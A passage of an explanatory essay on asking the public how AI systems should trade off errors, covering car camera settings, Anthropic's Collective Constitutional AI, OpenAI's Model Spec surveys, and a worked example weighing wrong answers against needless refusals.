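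The same public answer can therefore require different camera settings in different models of car. It would make more sense to ask people how many needless stops they would accept for one fewer failure to react to a pedestrian, a question they could answer without knowing what radar does. Engineers could then work out how heavily to weigh each type of camera error in each model, and repeat the calculation whenever they change the radar or retrain the network.

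The finished car also has to pass tests that don't depend on public opinion. One of the industry's aims is a "positive risk balance", meaning that using a system must be less risky than not using it. The manufacturer should not use a setting that fails this test, even if respondents like it.

### How AI companies have used public input

Companies that make language assistants have asked the public how the assistants should behave, which is a broader question than how they should err. In an Anthropic project described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), developers collected people's preferences about principles on Polis, an online deliberation platform. They turned these preferences into a "constitution", a set of principles in ordinary language, and trained a language model to follow it. But a principle doesn't specify how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one wrong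 answer.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its existing Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the models are meant to act. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made changes to it where they didn't. Like a median, broad agreement can hide a small group's objections to the rules that affect it most.

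OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Reviewing behaviour comes closer to the question of errors, since a reviewer can object to a needless refusal. But the company can't learn from an objection to one refusal how many wrong answers the reviewer would accept to avoid it.

Changing a document doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May, but still had considerable room for improvement. It thought most of the difference came from better training, though some might have come from changes to the rules. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes further investment in public feedback.

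Either company could add a question about errors to such an exercise. Suppose assistant X answers all of 100 questions and gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Assistant Y gets 70 right and 2 wrong, and declines the other 28 because it is unsure. Y avoids 8 wrong answers but gives up 20 right ones, so it is better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. By the first section's formula, a ratio of 2.5 corresponds to answering only when the chance of being right is above about 71%. Asking people to compare a few more pairs would narrow down their ratio. The company could then train the model accordingly, test it on new questions with known answers, and check whether its errors and refusals match what people chose.
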